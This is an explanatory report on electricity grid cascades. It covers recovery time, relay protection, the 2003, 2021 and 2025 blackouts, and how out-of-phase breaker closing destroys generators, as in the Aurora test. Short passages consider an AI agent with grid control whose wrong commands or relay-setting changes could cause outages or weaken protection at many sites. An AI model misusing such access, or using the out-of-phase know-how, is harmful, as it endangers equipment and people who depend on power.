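# Irreversible physical damage and long recovery times in infrastructure cascades

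## Outages, damage and the time it takes to recover

Some infrastructure failures last hours and others last months, depending mostly on whether anything slow to replace was broken. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power around midday on 28 April 2025, and by seven the next morning the Spanish grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's power on 20 September 2017, and the last neighbourhood got it back in August 2018 (Morris, 2018, *Power Restored to Last Neighborhood in Puerto Rico Affected by Hurricane Maria*).

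An outage is a loss of service. Physical damage is a change to equipment that operators cannot undo by command, only by repair or replacement. Either can happen without the other. A power outage can affect a whole country while all its equipment is intact, and a grid with enough spare capacity can lose a large transformer without interrupting service to any customer.

### The parts of a grid

A generator is a spinning machine, usually driven by steam, gas, water or wind, that turns motion into alternating current. The current's voltage completes 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. This rate is called the frequency, and all the large generators in one connected region turn in step. Most grids store little energy, so generators have to produce about as much as customers use at every moment. Producing too little slows the machines and lowers the frequency, while producing too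 much raises it. A controller on each machine, called the governor, adjusts the output to bring the frequency back. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), an American study of long blackouts, warns that voltage or frequency outside fairly narrow limits can damage equipment and makes a widespread blackout more likely.

Transformers change the voltage of electricity. A generator step-up transformer beside a power station raises the station's output to grid voltage, because less energy is lost over long distances at high voltage. Transmission lines then carry the power, at 115,000 to 765,000 volts in the United States, to substations, which are yards of switches and transformers that lower the voltage for local distribution wires. Large power transformers, rated at about 100 MVA (megavolt-amperes, roughly 100 megawatts) or more, link power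 stations and cities to the high-voltage grid. Manufacturers build many of them for one particular site, which makes them harder to replace when they fail.

The high-voltage grid is a mesh in which each point usually has at least two lines, so losing one need not cut off anyone's power. Local distribution networks mostly branch like a tree, with a single path to each customer. The National Academies found that most interruptions come from damage to these local networks by weather, accidents or ageing equipment. These outages tend to be small and the damage fairly easy to repair, so physical damage on its own does not make an outage long.

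A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current of a whole line or generator. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a breaker when the reading passes a limit. This automatic disconnection, called a trip, takes equipment out of service to protect it from damage. Relays act within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, without human approval.

Operators supervise the grid from a control room, often far from the equipment. Their remote control system, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects measurements from sensors in the substations and sends commands, for instance to open a breaker or raise a generator's output. Software combines the measurements into an estimate of the state of the whole grid, perhaps every 30 seconds. That is fast enough for operators to adjust the grid over minutes and hours, but too slow to protect a machine from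 a sudden fault. That protection has to come from relays next to the machine, which can act in a tenth of a second.

### How one failure leads to the next

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each loss puts extra load on other parts, causing them to fail or disconnect. The National Academies describe how a transmission line running near its capacity on a hot afternoon heats up, expands and sags, and how the current can arc to the trees below if they have grown too tall. A relay then disconnects the line, and the power it was carrying shifts at once to neighbouring lines. Operators have few means of directing that flow. The neighbouring lines also heat up and sag, and if one of them is disconnected, the rest have to carry even more.

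Rising voltage can cause a cascade, just as overloaded lines can. In Spain in 2025, it made one generator after another disconnect, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Either kind of disturbance can travel hundreds of miles in seconds or a few minutes, too fast for control room operators to deliberate much.

At each step of a cascade, a component either disconnects in time or suffers damage. Customers lose power in both cases, but recovery usually takes longer when components are damaged.

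### Three parts of the recovery time

Recovery consists of finding out what happened, repairing or replacing what broke, and restarting:

T = T(find out) + T(repair) + T(restart)

If nothing broke, the middle term is zero. The National Academies divide the work differently, into assessing the damage, providing people and parts, setting priorities and making the repairs, and they stress that many organisations do these things at the same time. One crew may be mending a line while another is still looking for faults twenty miles away, so the simple sum somewhat overstates the real time. The sum is still useful because the three terms grow for different reasons.

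Operators can quickly assess the state of the grid from their screens while the remote control system works. If the event has also knocked out communications, the utility has to send people to inspect the grid by truck or in aircraft that follow the lines. Floodwater and blocked roads can delay the start of these inspections.

Repair times have by far the widest range. Line crews can restore fallen poles and towers and replace the smaller transformers in a local network, and American utilities lend one another crews and equipment under standing agreements, sometimes across thousands of miles. But substations and their large transformers follow no standard design, so repairing or replacing them can take many months or even years, the National Academies estimate.

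Restarting takes time because most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. If a neighbouring region still has power, operators can restore supply inwards from the border with it. If not, they need a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that need no outside power. They may first build up islands, which are parts of the grid that run separately, and then join them. Operators reconnect customers in steps because production and use have to stay in balance throughout.

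Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 shows how long it can take to find out what has happened and restart a grid. A failure on a 500,000-volt line left 98.9% of the country without electricity, according to *Power Markets Weekly*, a bulletin from the energy consultancy DNV. Operators could not reconnect quickly because the remote control system of Transelec, a transmission company, had failed. Velar reports in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* that several black-start plants then failed to synchronise with the grid. The system took more than ten hours to restore, and coal units took about a day to start supplying power again.

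That restart went badly, but it still took only hours for the grid and a day for the slowest plants. If an outage lasts months, the most likely reason is the time needed to repair physical damage.

### Adding up the harm

The length of an outage is a poor measure of harm by itself, because people get their service back at different times. About 96% of Puerto Rico's customers had power again by April 2018, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, four months before the last neighbourhood did. A better measure adds up the outage hour by hour:

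H = Σ L(t) × h(t)

The variable t is the number of hours since the failure. L(t) is the service missing in that hour, measured in customers without power or megawatts not delivered, and h(t) is the harm that each unit of missing service does in that hour, measured in money or lives. The sum runs until the last customer has power again.

A long outage can cause more lost service than a short one that affects far more people, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a city of one million customers loses all its power and gets it back at an even pace over ten hours, losing five million customer-hours of service. Then suppose a wrecked transformer cuts off only 50,000 customers, but for six months. That is about 219 million customer-hours, some 44 times as much. In practice the utility would probably reroute power, bring in mobile generators or ration what it had. These measures all reduce L(t)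 during the wait for the repair, and they can matter as much as the repair date.

The harm done by each hour without power changes during an outage, but the figure of 44 also assumes that it stays constant. Harm per hour rises as batteries run down, fuel for backup generators runs out and food spoils. The National Academies note that sewage can back up soon after the pumps stop. Backup equipment is also less dependable than its owners hope, and a high percentage of the hospital generators in New York City failed during Superstorm Sandy in 2012. Harm per hour can also fall as families move in with relatives and firms shift work to another site. Some production is delayed rather than lost, because factories make it up at the weekend. The harm also depends on the kind of customer and on the weather, since an evening without electric heating can kill in January but is only a nuisance in May.

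The sum leaves out the direct harm from the failure. A gas explosion or a dam break can kill people in the first minutes, however soon service returns. A full count would add those deaths and the cost of the wrecked equipment.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility is best treated as a matter of degree that depends on what it takes to undo a failure. The times given here are order-of-magnitude estimates.

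| What undoes it | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A command | Seconds to hours | An intact line or generator that has tripped |
| A repair crew | Hours to weeks | Fallen poles, a burnt-out local transformer |
| A factory order | Months to years | A wrecked large power transformer with no spare |
| Nothing | Never | Deaths |

The same broken equipment can belong in different rows, depending on whether a spare is available. If a suitable spare is nearby, a crew can replace a large transformer, though the work is heavy. Without a spare, the utility has to wait out the lead time, which is the time from ordering equipment to its delivery. The number of spares also matters because each one covers only one loss. A common-cause failure, in which several units are lost at once from one cause, can use up the stock and leave the remaining sites waiting for replacements to be built.

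Failures can also get worse with time. An outage that operators could have ended with a command on the first evening may, if it continues, cause pipes to freeze in an industrial plant or kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home. Operators sometimes accept an outage to avoid damage. A utility that expects a flood can switch off a substation beforehand, because flooding does more harm to energised equipment, and the National Academies recommend that utilities plan for this. A relay that trips a line also takes it out of service to prevent damage.

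An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by issuing commands or settings, with little or no human approval of each. If a utility gave an agent operational control, a mistake by the agent could cause an outage that a command can undo, as human mistakes already do. Several of the largest blackouts began with errors in operation or in control systems, according to the National Academies. AméricaEconomía reported that Chile's grid coordinator blamed the 2025 blackout on a manoeuvre that the transmission company ISA InterChile carried out without reporting it and without a work permit. Breaking equipment should be harder, because the agent's commands would pass through the same breakers and relays as a human operator's. However, the National Academies say that relays and fuses provide only "some protection against egregious misoperation". The amount of protection depends on the machine and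 the command. A large-scale factory-order failure would probably require the same mistake at many sites, breaking more units than there are spares. A mistake could also kill people, either directly, as when a dam releases water onto people downstream, or slowly, through an outage that lasts too long, even if the grid is undamaged.

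## Why most grid cascades end with equipment switched off, not destroyed

In most grid cascades, relays disconnect equipment before it breaks. Without this protection, excessive current can melt aluminium conductors, and a turbine running at the wrong speed can break its blades, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). But each trip also puts an extra burden on the rest of the grid, which helps the cascade spread.

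### What relays measure

Too much current damages equipment by heating it. The heat released in a conductor is

Q = I² × R × t

where I is the current, R is the conductor's resistance and t is the time. Ten times the normal current heats a line a hundred times as fast. A short circuit, which engineers call a fault, can raise the current that far when a line touches a tree or the ground, and a relay then has to open the breaker within a fraction of a second. A line carrying half as much again as its rating may last many minutes. Many overcurrent relays therefore have a longer delay for a smaller excess.

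Relays on high-voltage lines usually also measure the ratio of voltage to current, known as the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A fault lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z drops, and it drops further when the fault is closer. Engineers use this to set a relay's zones by distance. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line, and the relay trips the line instantly for a fault there. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end of the line, and the relay waits one or two seconds before tripping, as a backup in case a relay or breaker nearer the fault fails. But an overloaded line can produce the same reading as a distant fault. If the current rises by 60% and the voltage sags by 10%, Z falls to 0.9/1.6, or 56% of its former value, even though there is no fault.

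High voltage can break down the insulation inside a transformer, causing a short circuit that can destroy the windings. Overvoltage relays disconnect the equipment before this happens, ideally after a delay long enough for brief spikes to pass. Low voltage is mainly a problem for motors, including those that drive a power station's essential pumps and fans. Motors stall at about 70% of normal voltage, according to the Task Force.

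A steam turbine's long blades can vibrate and crack when the wrong grid frequency makes it turn too slowly or too fast. This damage builds up over time, so the relay that disconnects the generator can have a delay of minutes just below the normal frequency but has to act almost at once far below it. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers to stop the frequency from falling before any generator trips. In North America in 2003, these generally started acting at 59.3 Hz, while the generators' own relays acted at about 57.5 Hz.

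A transformer can overheat even when neither voltage nor frequency is far from normal. The magnetic flux in its iron core is proportional to the voltage divided by the frequency. With the voltage 5% high and the frequency 5% low, the flux is about 11% above normal. Beyond a certain point the core cannot hold the extra flux, which spreads into the surrounding metal and heats it. Large generating units have one relay that measures this ratio for the generator and another for the transformer.

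A turbine overspeeds when its generator loses its load. After the breaker opens, steam still drives the turbine but the grid no longer resists it, so it accelerates until the plant's controls shut the steam valves. If there is time, it is safer to shut off the steam first and open the breaker only when the generator has begun to draw a little power from the grid. Some generators in New York shut down this way in 2003, and the Task Force found that the power they drew made the falling frequency worse.

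The strain a trip puts on the remaining equipment depends on what tripped. When a line trips, its power shifts to parallel lines. When a generator trips, all the remaining machines slow down, and the grid loses the voltage control that generator provided. Disconnecting customers relieves the generators but leaves high-voltage lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

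The 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began slowly. Three 345,000-volt lines in Ohio short-circuited to overgrown trees while carrying less than their rated load, and smaller lines then overloaded one after another. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped another large line, Sammis-Star. The line had no fault, but it was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, which gave the same reading as a distant short circuit. Another thirteen important lines tripped in a similar way in the next five minutes, some because utilities had given zone 2 relays the same long reach without any delay.

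The Task Force thinks that without these trips the lines might have carried their overloads for 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One line in Ohio lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. Operators might have used the time to recognise the problem and deliberately disconnect some customers. Shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped might have prevented the blackout.

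From 16:10:36 the cascade moved too fast for anyone to stop. With the direct routes cut, power for Detroit and Cleveland surged around Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Relays along the route tripped more lines. Within ten seconds the north-eastern United States and most of Ontario had become one large electrical island with too little generation, which then broke into smaller ones. Frequency rose to 63.4 Hz in an island in western New York that had too much generation, and fell to 56 Hz in Ontario, which had too little, before the province blacked out.

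In the 2003 Northeast blackout, at least 265 power stations with more than 508 generating units shut down. Only 29 units tripped before northern Ohio lost its last large line to Pennsylvania, and another 50 tripped while the region was splitting from the rest of the grid. The other 431, or 84%, tripped after isolated islands had formed. Most units tripped because of conditions on the grid, not internal faults.

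Despite these violent swings, physical damage was limited, which the National Academies say is why recovery was much faster than after other kinds of disaster. Most areas had full power again within hours, though some waited four days. The National Academies describe the August 1996 blackout, which split the grid of western North America into four islands, in the same way. All four had power again within nine hours.

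Some of the units lost in 2003 tripped unnecessarily. The Task Force found relays that had tripped units in conditions too mild to justify it, and many others whose settings were not coordinated with the automatic load shedding, so generators could drop out before their island could rebalance. Some undervoltage relays, for instance, acted at 90% of normal voltage or higher, although the Task Force saw no need for a threshold above 80%. The number of needless trips is unknown because the owners of 40% of the lost units gave no useful information about the cause. It is also unclear how much difference wider settings would have made. In eastern New York, the swings were so large and fast that supply and demand would probably not have balanced anyway.

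The Task Force treats the choice of settings as a problem of risk management. Tight settings protect a generator but can disconnect it when the grid most needs it. Protecting the generator also helps the grid to some extent, because one that stays connected too long and breaks can't help with the restart. The surviving island in western New York, with about 5,700 MW of demand, became the base for restoring both New York and Ontario. But the owner pays for a broken turbine, while customers across the region pay for a blackout, so owners who choose their own settings will probably make them too tight.

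### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, contrasts Spain's overvoltage collapse with the more usual blackouts in which one line trips after another.

The rise in voltage involved reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. A local shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage, and a surplus raises it. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so other equipment has to absorb it. Under the Spanish rules of the time, renewable plants absorbed an amount proportional to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant cut its output or tripped, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

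According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which details ENTSO-E's final report of March 2026, Spanish and French operators damped two episodes of oscillating power in the half hour before the grid collapsed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. They did this by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which also raised the voltage. Shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered it. But operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The grid operator had also decided to start a gas plant to steady the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start (Red Eléctrica, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular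 Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, some small units disconnected, and the voltage climbed |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in several provinces |
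| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected and the grid collapsed |

By 12:33:18, more than 2.5 GW of generation had gone offline in about 78 seconds, roughly a tenth of Spain's demand, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25.6 GW. These plants had also been absorbing reactive power, and losing that absorption mattered more than losing their output because it raised the voltage for all the other plants. The investigators' simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

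Spain's upper voltage limit was also too close to the level at which generators were allowed to disconnect. The normal ceiling for a 400,000-volt grid in Europe is 420,000 volts, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435,000 at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on when they entered service, so the margin was at most 5,000 volts, and some plants had none.

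Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Their relays were set to trip below the required voltage or without a delay, so a momentary spike was enough to trip them. Digital Substation reports that some relays measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, and that at least ten trips broke the requirements. Shortly after 11:00 that morning, transformers supplying the railway had already tripped at two substations near Zaragoza while the grid's voltage was within its permitted range. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformers' owner was slow to adjust them. Red Eléctrica has an interest in that explanation, since the investigators also criticised voltage control on the grid itself.

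Automatic load shedding operated as intended but could not stop the collapse, because it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers unloads the lines, which does not help when the voltage is already too high. According to the simulations, more spinning mass on the grid would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with Europe either. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia as well as the one in Spain.

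There is little sign that the blackout in Spain damaged equipment. ENTSO-E mentions no damage in its summary of the final report or in its press slides. Power Magazine lists the obstacles to restoration as failed voice communications, black-start units that were hard to start, unstable islands and poor information about small generators. These sources don't establish that nothing broke, because a grid can recover without every transformer. But Spain's transmission grid was working again in about 16 hours, so any equipment that did break cannot have been essential. The overvoltage was also brief. The voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report.

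The evidence is better for nuclear plants. Spain's nuclear safety regulator, CSN, found in its *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) that the plants' electrical protection had worked as designed. The four running reactors shut down automatically in response to low frequency. Many other relays never acted, because the grid collapsed before their timers ran out. The component failures were isolated. For example, a backup diesel generator did not start and a relief valve did not open, but neither failure endangered the plants.

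### Texas in February 2021

Texas came within minutes of a much larger failure on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold was shutting down power stations faster than operators could reduce demand. According to NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, from a joint inquiry by the North American grid reliability body and the US federal energy regulator, operators ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20 a.m. and soon another 1,000 MW, but generators kept failing and the frequency kept falling. It dropped below 59.4 Hz, a limit reported by the engineering publication The Zweig List. If the frequency had stayed below that limit for nine minutes, underfrequency relays would have tripped about 17,000 MW of generating units. It stayed there for more than four minutes before the cuts in demand raised it again.

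The nine-minute timer probably kept the Texas grid running. With instantaneous relays, like some of those in Spain, Texas would have lost the 17,000 MW as soon as the frequency fell below the threshold. The inquiry concluded that losing those units could have caused a complete blackout. Texas already had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of service over the two worst days, and it could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW from its neighbours.

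The inquiry supports the view that Texas risked a total blackout, but its account of the near-collapse gives no estimate of how long one would have lasted. The popular claim is weeks or months. The relays would have tripped the generators to protect them, so most of the turbines should have been fit to restart. Still, Texas was in a worse position than Spain because many of its plants had frozen or run short of gas, and it had little outside power to restart from. The inquiry also called for research into whether Texan black-start units would be available in such cold, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An outage of several days or longer therefore seems quite possible. It would have lasted months only if the black-start units had failed repeatedly or the cold had seriously damaged idle plants, and there is little evidence that either was likely.

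### Where protection fails to prevent damage

Relays cannot protect equipment if their thresholds are too high or their delays too long, and these mistakes are hard to find. ENTSO-E's investigators want grid operators to check relay settings after every unexpected trip, even on an ordinary day. This should uncover relays that act too early, but a relay that would act too late doesn't cause unexpected trips, so its owner may learn of the mistake only when a severe disturbance breaks the machine.

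Protection also depends on the breaker opening. In most substations the relay and breaker both run on a battery, because the grid's own voltage may collapse during a fault. If the breaker sticks or the battery is dead, the fault continues until a backup relay elsewhere cuts off the current. At the same current, a fault that lasts a second releases ten times as much heat as one that lasts a tenth of a second. This complicates the lesson of 2003, because zone 3 relays exist partly to cover for failed breakers. Many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using them on lines of 230,000 volts and above, which makes a cascade less likely, but a utility that removes them needs another backup.

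Slow heating can do harm without reaching a trip threshold. As a rule of thumb, the paper insulation in a transformer ages about twice as fast for every six-degree Celsius rise in temperature. A transformer that runs 18 degrees too hot would age eight times as fast, perhaps at a current too low to trigger its fault relays. Large transformers have temperature gauges and alarms, but these help only if the reading is right and someone reduces the load. The transformer may not fail until years later.

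The installed relays do not detect some other hazards. In 2003 an automatic breaker in Michigan reconnected a line whose two ends were 70 degrees out of phase, because the line had no relay to compare them. The Task Force found no evidence that this harmed nearby generators. Relays that measure current, voltage and frequency also cannot detect floodwater or a failed oil pump. Fast trips also do not always prevent damage. The National Academies report that overvoltage damaged two large step-up transformers when a solar storm blacked out Quebec in 1989. Even so, 83% of the power was back after nine hours.

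An AI agent that could change relay settings would be more dangerous than one that could only send commands, because one wrong rule could weaken protection at hundreds of sites at once. People have already made this kind of mistake on a large scale with the far-reaching relays of 2003, which the Task Force called a "common mode of failure" that sped up the cascade. Those relays tripped too soon, however, which left the equipment intact.

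## Commands that break machines and the Aurora generator test

Most commands that operators send to a grid, such as opening a breaker, shedding load or lowering a generator's output, can interrupt supply but do not break the equipment that receives them. A few can break a machine by connecting it to a source of energy that acts on it faster than its metal and insulation can withstand. The best-documented example is out-of-phase closing, in which a generator is connected to the grid while their voltage waves are out of step.

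### Why closing a breaker is riskier than opening one

Opening a breaker puts some stress on a generator because the sudden loss of load jolts its shaft, but the jolt can't be much larger than the power the machine was already carrying. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from the American power industry's research institute, cites a standard that switching uses up little or none of the shaft's working life if it changes the generator's output by no more than half its rating.

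Closing a generator's breaker connects it to all the other machines on the grid. Their combined mass is so much greater that they barely change speed, so nearly all the adjustment happens in the generator, and it happens at once. *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a report by the IEEE's relay committee (PSRC), ranks the events that stress a turbine's shaft most. The two worst both involve closing a breaker: connecting a generator badly out of phase, and reconnecting a line that still has a short circuit on all three of its conductors.

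### The current when the waves do not match

Before a generator joins the grid, an operator or an automatic synchronizer adjusts its speed and voltage to match the grid's. The breaker should then close when the two voltage waves line up. The phase angle, δ, measures how far apart the waves are. At 0 degrees they peak together, and at 180 degrees one is at its peak when the other is at its lowest point.

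IEEE standards require generators to withstand a breaker closing when the generator's and grid's voltage waves are up to 10 degrees apart, their frequencies differ by up to 0.067 Hz, and the generator's voltage is up to 5% above the grid's. At that frequency difference, the angle between the waves takes about 15 seconds to go through a full 360 degrees. It changes by less than two degrees in the 0.06 seconds a breaker might need to close, so small delays matter little in normal operation.

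If the voltages on the two sides are equal, the alternating current at the moment of closing is

I = 2V sin(δ/2) / X

where V is the voltage and X is the total reactance, meaning the opposition to alternating current from the magnetic fields of the generator, its transformer and the grid. Engineers express all three in "per unit", as multiples of the machine's rated values. Take V = 1 and X = 0.3. At 10 degrees the current is 2 × 0.087/0.3, or about 0.6 times the rated current, which is less than the machine carries at full load. At 180 degrees it is 2/0.3, or 6.7 times the rated current.

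A short circuit through the same reactance would draw 1/0.3, or 3.3 times the rated current. Closing 180 degrees out of phase doubles this because two opposed voltages drive the current instead of one. The first peaks are even higher because the sudden change adds a temporary direct current to the alternating current.

Manufacturers have to build generators to survive a short circuit at their terminals, where only the generator's own reactance limits the current. In an example from IEEE PSRC, the generator has a reactance of 0.20 per unit, its transformer 0.10 and the grid 0.033. A short circuit at the terminals draws 5 times the rated current, and closing the breaker 180 degrees out of phase with the grid draws 6 times. With a weak enough grid or a transformer of high enough reactance, the closing current would drop below 5 times. Whether a bad closing exceeds what the windings were built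 for therefore depends partly on the site.

### Windings, shafts and fatigue

Howard, Andrews and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lessons Learned From Generator Destructive Testing* that the magnetic forces on a generator's windings grow with the square of the current. At 6.7 times the rated current, the forces are about 44 times those at full load. They can shake the ends of the windings, where the conductors bend round outside the iron core, until the insulation cracks, which may cause a short circuit later. The same current flows through the generator step-up transformer and strains its windings.

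The shaft between the turbine and the generator twists, because the grid's magnetic force pulls the generator's rotor into line while the heavy turbine keeps turning as before. Part of this force is steady and part reverses at the grid's frequency. A steam turbine usually has several heavy sections along one shaft, which can twist back and forth against each other like weights on a spring. A single jolt can keep them swinging for several seconds, and a generator that has only just joined the grid carries almost no load to damp the motion.

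A generator's shaft can break while its windings survive, because the twist in the shaft does not rise and fall with the current. Engineers doubted this until shafts failed in two gas turbine units at an American utility, Consumers Power. *Shaft torques during out-of-phase synchronization* (Krause, Hollopeter and colleagues, 1977) describes simulations at Purdue University, which found that closing the breaker out of phase could twist the shaft two to three times as hard as its design allowed, without the current exceeding that of a short circuit at the terminals. The simulations show that closing out of phase could have broken the Consumers Power shafts, but they do not establish that it did.

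Damage to a shaft also accumulates. Each severe twist uses up part of the metal's fatigue life, and engineers add up the percentages from bad closings, nearby short circuits, and ordinary starts and stops. If each bad closing uses up 30% of a shaft's life, the machine may pass every test after the first three and then break at the fourth. An old machine could break at the first, so it is hard to predict the result of any one mistake. According to a generator standard quoted by EPRI, the most severe closings might require rewinding the stator (the stationary windings), replacing the rotor, or both.

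### The Idaho test of 2007

In March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it out of phase. The US Department of Homeland Security ran the test, known as Aurora, to show that computer commands could break heavy machinery. Waltman's *Aurora*, an article on 840 pages of documents that the department later released, reports that the test took almost a year to plan and three minutes to carry out. A diesel generator of that weight typically produces a few megawatts, less than a hundredth of the output of a large steam turbine.

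CNN broadcast a video of the test that September. ITPro Today's *Can Your Generator Be Hacked?* (2007) describes the machine shaking, bolts shearing off and white and black smoke. The closings destroyed the generator and its coupling, the part that joins two shafts, according to Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents*. An early news report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*, called the machine an "industrial turbine", which made the test sound more directly relevant to large power stations than it was.

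The test showed that breaker commands alone can destroy a generator, and that this generator's relays did not prevent the damage. Control Global's *aurora is real and still not being addressed* argues that the result applies to every kind of rotating machine. The physics partly supports this, because the formula for the closing current has no term for the machine's size. But the damage also depends on the reactance, the shaft and the protection, which all vary. A large steam turbine has a longer and more complicated shaft than a diesel set, which may make it more vulnerable, but the reactance of its step-up transformer limits the current. The Idaho machine also went through several closings, so we can't estimate from the test what a single mistaken closing would do to a large turbine.

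### The dispute over realism

Some sceptics thought the researchers had faked the result. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* denies this. It says that relay experts planned the test to match real conditions and did not disable equipment such as synchronism-check relays, which stop a breaker from closing when the waves do not match. Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer who co-wrote the article, repeated the point in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020). He also quoted an opposing view from Dragos, an industrial security company, which said in 2019 that it was "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible" to get such a result by manipulating equipment directly. IEEE PSRC's view is closer to that of Dragos, since it assumes that an attacker would first have to defeat the normal synchronizing logic.

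Weiss and his co-authors were working on, or supporting, a programme to fit protective devices, so they had a stake in the test's credibility. The test was still probably genuine, because Weiss checked his account with people who had run it and the damage is what physics would predict. But this doesn't show how typical the Idaho generator's protection was. Even if the researchers disabled none of it, a large power station may have safeguards that this generator lacked.

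The argument has been harder to settle because there is little evidence. Zeller, an engineer at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, complained in *Myth or reality* (2011) that uncorroborated reports of attacks made the people best placed to prevent them more sceptical. Weiss's own examples have this weakness. For instance, he writes that an event of this kind damaged the motors of an American data centre's cooling system but does not name the site.

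The industry responded slowly. NERC sent utilities a first notice in mid-2007. In October 2010 it sent nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners a recommendation and asked for progress reports every six months, but it did not make the measures compulsory. By 2013 only two utilities were fitting devices designed for this hazard, according to Power Magazine, although each device cost less than a few thousand dollars. That count excludes utilities that instead changed their existing relays or tightened access to them.

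Power Magazine suggests that regulation may have discouraged utilities from fitting the devices, because doing so could have brought more substations under strict cybersecurity rules. One utility's study had also suggested that the devices could make the grid less reliable. This worry is reasonable because, as EPRI explains, such a device has to recognise when a generator has separated from the grid without mistaking an ordinary change in load for a separation. If it is too sensitive, it will disconnect healthy generators during a disturbance, as other relays did in 2003. The argument continued in October 2025, when an Energy Central columnist complained that network security specialists lacked the technical skills to deal with the problem.

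### Accidents without an attacker

Accidents are better evidence about large machines than the Idaho test, because they happened at working power stations and nobody was trying to cause damage. In December 2020 a circuit breaker closed out of phase and damaged the rotor of an 800 MVA steam turbine generator. The unit was out of service for 98 days at a total cost of about $16 million, including about $7 million for repair, transport and labour, according to Nagpal, Gu and colleagues in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*.

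IEEE PSRC also describes a step-up transformer that developed a short circuit to ground after its generator was connected to the grid 180 degrees out of phase. A second connection at 180 degrees destroyed the transformer. The committee reports only "significant downtime", but replacing a large transformer without a spare can take far longer than 98 days.

Wiring errors usually cause such accidents. A synchronizer reads the high voltages through instrument transformers that scale them down, and a crew that swaps two wires or picks the wrong phase can shift the reading by 60, 120 or 180 degrees. The synchronizer then closes the breaker when the generator and the grid are out of phase by that angle. IEEE PSRC blames most of these events on inadequate testing before the equipment's first use.

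The clearest account comes from BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, which twice connected a 526 MVA hydroelectric generator 180 degrees out of phase with the grid over five days in December 2021. The unit was returning to service with a new step-up transformer and modernised controls, and the crew was testing a backup way of connecting it, through a 500,000-volt breaker. An installer had connected a small instrument transformer backwards because its terminals were not in the order shown on the wiring drawing. A voltage check should have caught the mistake, but the worker's handwritten notes left out the relevant reading, and someone filled in the official form from the previous unit's report, which showed perfect values.

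The first closing, on 3 December, caused a disturbance that tripped a neighbouring generator. The crew found a configuration error in that machine's governor and blamed it for the trip. They also suspected that the new unit had closed at a poor angle, but they attributed this to a change in the breaker's closing time. On 7 December they therefore closed the breaker by hand, using a synchroscope, a dial that shows the phase angle. The operator closed it exactly when the dial showed the generator in phase with the grid, but the generator was actually 180 degrees out of phase.

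No generator relay tripped either time. After the second closing, the crew ran a 30-hour heating test on the new transformer before they looked closely at the recorded data, which showed a current peak of 232,000 amperes in a machine rated at 19,000. Nagpal and colleagues put the torque at 3.7 times its rated value, in a disturbance that lasted more than a second. A lightning strike on a line 91 kilometres away had once produced 2.3 times the rated torque in a similar generator at the plant, but for only a twentieth of a second.

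Inspectors found no damage to the generator or its transformer. Two sections of bushing, the insulation around a conductor, failed a high-voltage test and had to be replaced, but nobody could tell whether the closings had caused the failures. The site's total reactance, about 0.375, probably helped prevent damage. With that value, the formula gives a closing current of 5.3 times the rated value, just below the 5.6 times that a short circuit at the terminals would have drawn. The inspectors could not measure how much the two closings had shortened the machine's life.

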